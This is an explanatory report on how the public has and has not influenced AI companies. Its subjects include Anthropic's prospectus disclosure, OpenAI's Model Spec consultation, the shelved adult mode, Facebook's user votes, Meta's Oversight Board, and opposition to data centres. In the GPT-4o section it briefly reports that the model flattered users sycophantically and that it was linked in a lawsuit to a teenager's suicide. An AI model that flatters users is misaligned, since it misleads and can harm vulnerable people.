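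Anthropic's system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before. In it, the company wrote that the model had not met the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a single model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the card says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The second is a doubling in the company's overall pace of progress, either observed or expected, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. The prospectus based its conclusion on future models and the overall rate of progress. As an invented example, suppose progress is now 1.9 times the normal rate and Anthropic expects its next model to raise it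 to 2.2. The company can then say it expects a doubling, even though the current model has not produced one.

Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check that expectation. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic had redacted them. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, so someone who followed the company's safety documents but not its share sale could easily have missed the change.

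Liability may help explain why investors heard first. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, has a materially false statement or a misleading omission. They generally don't have to prove the company intended to mislead them, and they can recover losses up to the offering price of their shares. Directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable. In a large offering, the possible damages are far greater than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation, and investors can sue without waiting for the Attorney General.

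This gives lawyers a strong reason to correct any sentence that might look misleading later. American courts have allowed lawsuits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Such cases encourage corrections like the one Anthropic made on 2 November, when it went from saying that it might miss an acceleration to admitting that it had missed one.

But the timing does not prove that liability caused the revisions. SEC staff often ask companies to clarify a filing, and five days before Anthropic announced its decision, METR had published its view that the threshold might already have been crossed. New internal evidence could also have changed the company's mind. Anthropic can keep revising the text until the registration takes effect, and it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

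The admission may not have been hard for Anthropic to make, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors who accept that plan could see meeting the threshold as good news. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Securities law does little to correct this, because it requires companies to disclose what matters to the value of an investment, so a danger to the public counts only to the extent that it could cost shareholders money. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

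## How have AI companies asked the public how their models should behave?

A public consultation could in principle influence a company's decisions, whereas system cards and prospectuses describe decisions it has already made. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all run consultations on AI, but these mostly asked how a model should talk to people, for example about politics or sex, rather than whether the company should build or release it.

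### The experiments of 2023

All three companies ran their first consultations on AI behaviour in 2023, and each used a different method.

| Exercise | Who took part | Method | Result | Did it reach a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "democratic inputs" grants | Ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, and the people they recruited | Each team got $100,000 to build a way of collecting views, such as moderated video discussions | Prototypes and lessons about method | No known case |
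| Collective Constitutional AI, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 American adults | Participants wrote statements about how AI should behave and voted on each other's | A "public constitution" and a test model trained on it | Yes, one principle |
| Meta's Community Forum, with Stanford University | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Participants read briefings, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same poll before and after | Majorities accepted human-like chatbots, and chatbots that use past conversations, if users are told | No known case |

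OpenAI said at the start that the results of its grant programme would not bind it, but the programme led the company to set up a team for "collective alignment", its name for using the views of many people to shape how models behave.

Anthropic used public input to train a model, in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the organisers turned the most widely supported statements into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the first showed less social bias.

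Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the experiment. This is a clear case of public input reaching a product. The change was also easy to make, since Anthropic chose one principle that it had no commercial reason to resist.

People in Meta's forum had more time and information than those in the other two, and could change their minds after hearing from others. But their answers suited Meta, which already wants its chatbot to use past conversations because it sells personalised services. The forum therefore did not show how Meta would respond to answers it didn't like.

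### How OpenAI's 2025 study worked

OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a published document that says how a company's models should behave. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, the company said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes, but conceded that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives. That August, it reported a fuller attempt to gather public input in *Collective alignment* (2025).

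OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each, rather than asking them to read its 63-page Model Spec. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also rated a list of criteria that a good answer might meet, and could add their own.

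The requests covered parts of the Model Spec on which people could reasonably disagree. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers using the same data, lists 12 of these parts, including the rules on fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation. One request was for help explaining a family's beliefs about homosexuality to a child. Another came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued.

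OpenAI compared people's preferences with its rules by giving the same requests and answers to an AI model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker. This model ranked the four answers to each request by how well they followed the Model Spec. Where its rankings differed from the participants' rankings, OpenAI looked for a change to the Model Spec that would bring them closer.

The company tried two ways of revising the wording. In the first, a model studied the disagreements, drafted new wording, and kept whatever made the ranker agree more often with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method would not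 work with a million participants, because a researcher could not read all their responses.

OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt, weighing participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, practical limits, and risks the participants had not been asked about. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Members of the public have no vote, so the process is only consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

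### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI reported that people agreed with the Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing how often people and the Ranker would have agreed by chance.

Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst, which gives six pairs to compare. A ranker that orders them A, C, B, D reverses only B and C, so it matches the participant on five of the six pairs, or 83%. A random ranking would match three pairs on average, or 50%. Under this pairwise measure, 80% agreement means matching an average of 4.8 pairs out of six, which is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds. A random ranking matches at least five of the six pairs one time in six.

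Other measures have different baselines. If "agreed" meant that the person and the ranker had the same favourite among the four answers, chance would give 25%. If it meant that they put all four in the same order, chance would give about 4%, because there are 24 possible orders. Agreement of 80% would be remarkable on either measure.

OpenAI did not define the measure behind its 80% figure. It may have been pairwise, since the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues used pairwise measures with a 50% baseline. That study also shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers turned participants' criteria into a score for each answer and tested the scoring on new answers to some of the same requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time. When the researchers compared the same scores with the average of everyone's rankings, agreement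 rose to about 75%, because averaging had removed much of the disagreement among individuals.

The ranker's training may have raised the 80% figure. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranker had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people tend to like, even where the Model Spec was vague. The scores built from participants' own criteria give some reason to suspect this, because on the original answers they matched the crowd's average order on only about 60% of pairs. If the 80% was also measured on pairs, a model applying OpenAI's rules predicted people's choices better than the criteria those people had written and rated. But the scoring method was crude, so the comparison is only suggestive.

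An average can also hide the disagreements that matter most. For example, if people and the ranker agreed 90% of the time on four-fifths of requests and 40% on the rest, the average would still be 80%. In the actual study, agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had deliberately picked contentious subjects, so agreement on ordinary requests might have been higher.

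### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after publishing the study. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company credited "several other improvements" to the public input but did not list them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives the text of one adopted change and the reasons for rejecting two others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three decisions.

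| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | The old wording left room for doubt |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individual voters on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and product work first |

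The adopted change says political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. A user could ask for a speech supporting a named candidate, but not for a message that exploits one voter's fears. OpenAI distinguished such clarifications, which bring the wording closer to what it already intended, from changes of principle. Clarifications help readers but require the company to give up almost nothing.

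The two requests OpenAI turned down concerned its rules on erotica and political targeting. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in its hierarchy, especially those at "platform" level, which neither users nor outside developers could override. The summary of the February 2025 version in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* places both rules at that level. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules OpenAI treated as most important.

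In both cases, participants wanted fewer restrictions and OpenAI kept the stricter rule. This counts against the expectation that public input will restrain a reckless company. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, because the people it might manipulate were not the ones asking for it. But the company alone decided that this reason outweighed the participants' preference, without having to persuade them.

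Even an adopted change does not immediately alter what ChatGPT does. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI warned that its models in use did not yet fully follow the document. In October 2026 the company reorganised the text around five values, including honesty and care, and changed some default behaviour. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention public input.

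### What happened to the adult mode

OpenAI's later decisions about erotica offer a rare chance to see what happened to one request after a consultation. The company was already considering allowing erotica when it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, so the idea did not start with the participants. In August, a large share of the participants supported the idea, but OpenAI deferred it.

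Less than two months after the survey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, saying he wanted to "treat adult users like adults." Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* links the announcement to the company's new parental controls and automatic age detection, which Altman felt made it safe to relax some restrictions. The survey may have encouraged OpenAI, but there is no sign that it prompted the announcement.

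OpenAI then delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports. Several groups had objected:

- Investors took fright after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images of minors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).
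- Employees worried about the effects on users, and one senior employee left over the plan.
- OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed it. One warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

The company's age-detection system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so if that error rate held across all of them, the system would have let through about 12 million.

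The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that investors' criticism and resistance inside OpenAI were decisive in ending its plans for a ChatGPT adult mode. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, the risk was high and the feature would have contributed little to OpenAI's business. The company was also cutting other projects. It closed its video app Sora the same week to concentrate on products such as coding assistants.

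When OpenAI ended its adult mode project, it gave up a product that some customers would presumably have paid for, since Axios describes demand for AI-generated erotica as booming. But the company expected to lose little, and its change of strategy might have ended the project even without protest. The decision is therefore at most a weak example of a company giving up revenue in response to protest.

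The consultation did not cause the change either, because the people OpenAI surveyed had wanted the feature. Investors and skilled employees, unlike survey participants, could hurt OpenAI if it ignored them. The well-being advisers had less power. They had objected before the company stopped, which suggests that their advice alone was not enough.

By September 2026, the survey's participants still did not have what they had asked for. The adult mode had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

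This does not mean that OpenAI should have followed the survey. Participants judged each answer without considering children's safety or the danger that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which OpenAI listed among the study's limitations. Those concerns later helped to stop the feature. Participants might also have answered differently if they had seen the 12% error rate.

### Anthropic's 81,000 interviews

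Anthropic has consulted far more people than OpenAI, but on a different subject. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of the model, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviews covered what they hoped to get from AI, whether they had begun to get it, and what worried them. In the results, published in March 2026, many people wanted AI to help them work better or free up their time, and common worries included unreliable answers and job losses.

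Interviews can reveal concerns that a ranking exercise would miss, because people answer in their own words and the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. An AI interviewer can do this on a scale that no team of human researchers could manage. But Anthropic's researchers also had to rely on AI to sort tens of thousands of transcripts into categories, so the published percentages depend on how the AI categorized them.

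No decision by Anthropic is known to have resulted from the interviews. One would be hard to identify, because the company asked people about their hopes and fears rather than asking them to make a particular choice. The interviews also have commercial value. If Anthropic made Claude more reliable because users had complained about errors, it would be using the interviews the way companies use market research.

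### OpenAI's follow-up in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published CoVal, a dataset that records which answers people preferred and why. It contains 986 of the original requests and about 15,000 criteria, some supplied by OpenAI and others written by participants. To test the criteria, the researchers showed 982 people new answers to 140 of the requests. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the original study.

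Hitzig and colleagues also scored five versions of GPT-5 against the full list of criteria and against a shortened list of up to four per request. All five scored above 50%, and the lowest score went to an internal version that more often complied with harmful requests. The researchers warned that the criteria reflect the biases of the people surveyed, and that a model trained to satisfy them might produce long answers just to cover every criterion. For these reasons, they did not recommend simply aiming for a higher score.

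The data show where participants disagreed. When someone asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some participants wanted the arguments on both sides and others wanted the model to take a clear position. To make the shortened list, the researchers kept the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other, which usually removes one side of such a dispute. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant asked for no moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, but the shortened list requires the answer to mention gender equality.

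Outsiders can examine the full list and object to choices like that one, which is an advantage over reporting only conclusions. But the researchers presented the data as a tool for diagnosis and research, and reported no change to a product or to the Model Spec.

### Who counts as the public

In *Who is the public?* (2026), written after a small conference she ran at UC Berkeley that August, Jessica Dai asks whom such exercises should represent. She supports public feedback on AI and thinks it could influence important decisions. But "the public" might mean a product's users, participants in a paid study, or respondents to an opinion poll, and these groups can want different things.

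Users know the product best. Records of their conversations show what they do when nobody has set them a task, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards. Users are also more likely than other people to think well of the product. Dai describes poll results presented at the conference in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

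That difference limits what the 81,000 interviews can show. The participants volunteered, whereas a random sample of that many Claude users would have had a margin of error of less than half a point on any percentage. Even a perfect sample of users, however large, would leave out everyone who avoids AI, cannot afford it, or has lost work because of it.

A company could reply that it has good reason to listen to its users about how a chatbot should talk to them. This argument is persuasive for tone or length, but much weaker when the decision affects other people, as with political manipulation or sexual images of someone who did not consent.

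OpenAI's study paid its participants, so it did not have to rely on its own customers, but pay also influences who takes part. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. The same sum is worth much more in some other countries, and nobody at the conference was sure how this affects who signs up. OpenAI also required participants to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

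Each result also came from fewer than 1,000 people. In the CoVal data, an average of about 17 people rated the criteria for each request. If 17 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points in either direction. Patterns across hundreds of requests are more reliable, but a handful of people effectively decided what a good answer on rural Senegal should contain, and possibly none of them had been there.

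Dai thinks polls can still support rough judgements, particularly when people are unhappy. She gives the example of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In national polls, new data centres were about as unpopular as nuclear or coal plants, or more so. People in San Francisco's technology industry tended to dismiss this opposition as misinformation, and a rough poll was enough to show that they had misjudged it.

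### Who asks the questions and who checks the answers

Even with a better sample, someone who objects to a data centre near their home could not say so by ranking four chatbot answers. OpenAI chose which parts of the Model Spec to study, and AI models wrote the answers that people ranked. People could choose only among the options they were given, as with the playgrounds in Arnstein's account.

OpenAI partly addressed this by letting participants write their own criteria. But only the person who wrote a criterion saw and rated it, so an unusual idea could not win support from others. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, by contrast, people voted on each other's statements. Dai also considers letting anyone report a problem instead of recruiting people for a study. People could then raise subjects the company had not thought of, though those with the most time or the strongest feelings would probably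 send the most reports.

A company can reasonably answer that somebody has to narrow the subject. Few people would read a 63-page document and comment on every rule, and concrete examples are easier to judge than abstract principles. Publishing the data also lets critics check whether the company's examples were slanted, but they still can't find out how people would have answered questions the company didn't ask.

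OpenAI acknowledged that it had not shown participants its final proposals, a weakness in the last step of its study that would have been easier to fix. Someone who preferred a frank answer about one politician had not necessarily endorsed a general rule on political content, and having a model interpret their written reasons is a poor substitute for asking them. OpenAI invited many of the same people back for the follow-up, but it asked them to rank new answers rather than approve new rules.

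Asking participants to approve the final wording would have taken little effort and would have revealed any misunderstanding. It would not have given them power over the decision, since OpenAI could still have ignored a "no". A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot and hear evidence before making recommendations, has the same limitation unless the company agrees in advance to be bound by the result.

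## When has the public had real power over an AI company's decision?

When OpenAI turned down two requests from the people it surveyed in 2025, those people had no way to make it reconsider. In other cases, people could penalize the company for refusing or turn to someone with the power to overrule it.

| Case | Who wanted to influence the company | What they could do if it refused |
|---|---|---|
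| Facebook's votes, 2009–2012 | Users | Outvote it, but only if 30% of all users took part |
| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Users appealing against moderation decisions | Get a binding ruling on a particular post |
| Return of GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users | Cancel their subscriptions |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025 | Charities, former staff and academics | Persuade two attorneys general to go to court |
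| Data centres | Residents | Press officials to refuse permission, or vote for a ban |

### Facebook's user votes

Social media companies gave users a formal say before AI companies did. In February 2009, Facebook users protested against new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights to whatever they posted. Facebook restored the old terms and promised to let users vote on future changes. The results would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part.

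More than 600,000 people voted that April, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. Facebook had 200 million active users, so the rule required 60 million votes. The company adopted the documents anyway, but it had written them itself and most voters approved of them, so it gave up nothing by following the vote. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called the exercise "democracy theatre".

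Facebook talked of lowering the turnout threshold, but it was still 30% in June 2012. Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reports that 342,632 of about 900 million users voted that month and that Facebook did not follow the result.

In the last vote, in December 2012, Facebook proposed to share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram, and to stop holding votes. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook's announcement of the result, reports that 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88%) wanted to keep the existing rules. The result would have been binding only if 30% of users had voted, which by then meant about 300 million people, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook adopted the changes, ending users' right to vote.

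Facebook had a reasonable argument for ignoring these results, since fewer than one user in a thousand had voted and people who vote on a data policy are probably not typical. But the company could have addressed that by polling a random sample. Instead it kept a threshold so high that no vote got much more than 1% of the required turnout. Schrage credited users' written comments, along with talks with regulators, for some clearer wording on data sharing, so users may still have had a little influence.

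### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later gave an outside body power that did not depend on turnout. This body, the Oversight Board, began work in 2020 with funding from Meta. Its members are academics, journalists and other prominent figures. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. The Board's rulings on these cases bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not, as Dawn explains.

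Meta follows much of the Oversight Board's advice, but the published percentages overstate how much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the share at 80% of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but this includes any that Meta had only agreed to explore. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* puts the share at 74% of 317, which includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does.

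A more detailed list from Meta gives the status of 89 recommendations in the second half of 2025. Meta had completed 21, or 24%. Another 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects, and Meta planned no further updates on two. Some of the unfinished ones may be recent, so the share Meta eventually carries out could be higher.

The Oversight Board's binding rulings cost Meta little, because restoring one post hardly affects its revenue. The Board can only comment on larger decisions. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes.

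The Board's work has widened over time. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the Board will examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. An AI company could easily copy this arrangement for account bans or refused requests. Giving an outside panel a binding vote on whether to release a model would put far more money at stake, and Meta never gave its Board comparable power.

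### The return of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users had no formal say in OpenAI's decisions, but in August 2025 they got one reversed within days. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from the menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, some said they had lost a friend, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. About a day later, Sam Altman said that people on the $20-a-month plan could have GPT-4o back. It soon returned for all paying customers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

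Free users did not get the model back, which suggests that OpenAI was responding to the threat of losing subscriptions. It accepted the computing expense of running an extra model and a more complicated product, but it did so to protect revenue. The episode is therefore poor evidence that public pressure can make a company give up revenue.

The pressure may also have pushed OpenAI toward a less cautious choice. GPT-4o was prone to flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made this worse. When OpenAI tested the models with prompts designed to invite flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. The users most attached to GPT-4o may have included those its flattery could harm most. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify ChatGPT, so users did not overturn a safety decision.

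Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. In September, OpenAI began passing emotionally sensitive conversations to a stricter model, although many of GPT-4o's supporters objected. More families sued in November, but OpenAI denies responsibility.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure included free users, who couldn't select the model, it understated the model's popularity among paying customers. Even so, the protesters now had fewer subscriptions to cancel, and the lawsuits had made keeping the model riskier.

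### OpenAI's restructuring

Few of the people who objected to OpenAI's new corporate structure could hurt its sales, so they turned to state officials. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later came to control the company that sells OpenAI's products. That company capped investors' returns. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic uses, and giving the non-profit shares instead of control.

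Two groups of critics wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. A coalition of more than 50 California non-profits and community groups wanted the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, which it feared the company would undervalue. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers asked the two officials to stop OpenAI's restructuring and keep the non-profit in charge.

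The attorneys general supervise charities, so they could sue if OpenAI's non-profit gave up its assets too cheaply or abandoned its purpose of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They had no general power to set safety rules for AI. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been expensive, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had the right to cut its planned investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

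In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In October both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead with conditions.

| Issue | What critics wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit stays in charge | It appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | The limit stays | OpenAI removed it |
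| The charity's assets | Full value, under independent control | The non-profit received about 26% of the company, and the right to more shares if its value rises enough |
| Safety | An enforceable duty to put the mission before profit | On safety matters, directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the non-profit can halt a release |

OpenAI also appointed a commission to gather views from community groups, but asked it to advise on how the non-profit should use its money, not on who should control the company. The commission reported in July, two months after OpenAI's main concession, so its recommendations cannot have led to that concession. OpenAI later set up a $50 million grant fund for non-profits.

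After most of a year of negotiations, the attorneys general got OpenAI to give up a structure it had wanted and accept a committee with the power to delay its products. The civic groups helped by raising the issue, but their influence is hard to measure because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was also suing to stop the restructuring.

The concessions have two weaknesses. When the deal was made, every director of the non-profit except Zico Kolter, the Gray Swan co-founder who chaired the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Investors also got what they had most wanted, ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

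### Data centres and planning permission

Residents have more direct power over data centres, because developers usually need local permission to build them. Officials who grant it against their voters' wishes may lose the next election.

Estimates of how many projects residents have stopped vary with what is counted. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that local opposition delayed as well as those it blocked. Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report Data Center Watch's figures for other periods. According to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), the climate company Relae counts only cancellations.

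| Period | What was counted in the United States | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

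Of the 16 cancelled projects, local governments refused permission for seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Seven projects were cancelled in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*.

The dollar figures are very rough. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy STL Partners that opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment in Europe and $77 billion in the United States. The consultancy's US figure is well below what Data Center Watch found in the first three months of 2026 alone.

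On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the right to approve or reject any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That right puts them near the top of Arnstein's ladder, at least for large building projects.

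In July, New York's governor put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, 2026). The state called it the country's first such statewide pause.

But these restrictions may hardly slow the industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined more than 300 local moratoriums project by project. It expected them to delay three projects, totalling about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the others already had permits, lay outside the restricted area, or would not start building until the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis expected the country to add 38 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and the delayed projects equal about 6% of that. Its figures exclude a pause by Texas's environmental agency.

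This is consistent with the higher counts, since moratoriums are only one way to stop a project. A company that loses one site can build on another. It then loses time and money, but the total supply of computing power may barely change.

Officials who oppose a project can also lose. Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents, refused in September 2025 to rezone farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled the next month. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that the settlement included $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. Residents then failed to get a referendum, and one of them challenged the settlement in court, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026).

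Broadband Breakfast's *Michigan Township Opposition Fails to Stop OpenAI Data Center* (2026) reports that construction on the $16 billion project was under way by May 2026. The $14 million in payments is less than 0.1% of that sum. The township's refusal won it some money, but its planning board had less power than the developer's lawyers.

### What the companies promised residents

Opposition to data centres has led companies to promise money. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (January 2026), Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres, so that residents' bills would not rise. It also promised to replace more water than it uses, publish water figures for each region, train local workers and add to local tax revenue. Microsoft called it "politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay for the extra electricity,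 and said that large building programmes progress only when communities think they will gain more than they lose.

A week later, OpenAI promised in *Stargate Community* (2026) to pay its own way on energy and to write a plan for each site based on local views. Its list of sites includes Saline Township, whose board had voted against the project.

If the companies keep these promises, they will pay for power lines and generators that other customers might otherwise have helped to fund. They made these costly promises because they feared what residents and politicians might do. President Trump had also pressed them to pay, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) notes that many details of both plans were unclear. State regulators also have to approve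 electricity rates. The promises may still save the companies money if higher electricity bills cost less than losing a site.

Most residents have been fighting over electricity, water and land. Stopping a data center gives them no say over how a company tests its models, and getting the company to pay for a new substation doesn't make those models safer.

### Landemore's citizens' assembly

An American company needs local permission to build a data centre but no permit to release a model. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly to give the public a say in how fast AI develops. Landemore had made a similar case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

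In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that neither company can safely slow down alone, and that the American and Chinese governments face the same problem. They compare this problem to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare.

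An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on trust. Suppose that six companies would each gain 10 from a shared slowdown. A company that races gets 4 whatever the others do, and a company that slows down while any other races gets nothing. Slowing down is worthwhile if

10 × (chance that all five others slow down) > 4.

If a company thinks each of its five rivals is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The expected gain is 3.3, so the company races. If it raises its estimate for each rival to 90%, the chance rises to 59% and the expected gain to 5.9, so it slows down.

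Landemore and Tang think two things could create that trust. One is verification by outside evaluators who work inside the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. The other is a witness whom every side believes, because evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own danger thresholds can't reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. They propose that this witness be an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

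This only works if the situation is a stag hunt. If a company would gain 15 by racing while the others slowed down, it would race even if it trusted them completely. Anthropic's safety policy fits the stag hunt, the more hopeful case. The company promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances if its leading competitors have strong protections, though writing such a policy is much easier than actually delaying a model.

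### What Tang reports from Taiwan

Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where criminals in 2024 were using AI-made videos of celebrities in fraudulent advertisements. Tang says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose a representative group of about 450 volunteers. They met online in groups of about ten, with AI tools helping to moderate and summarise the discussions. The volunteers wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, and to compensate victims if they failed to do so.

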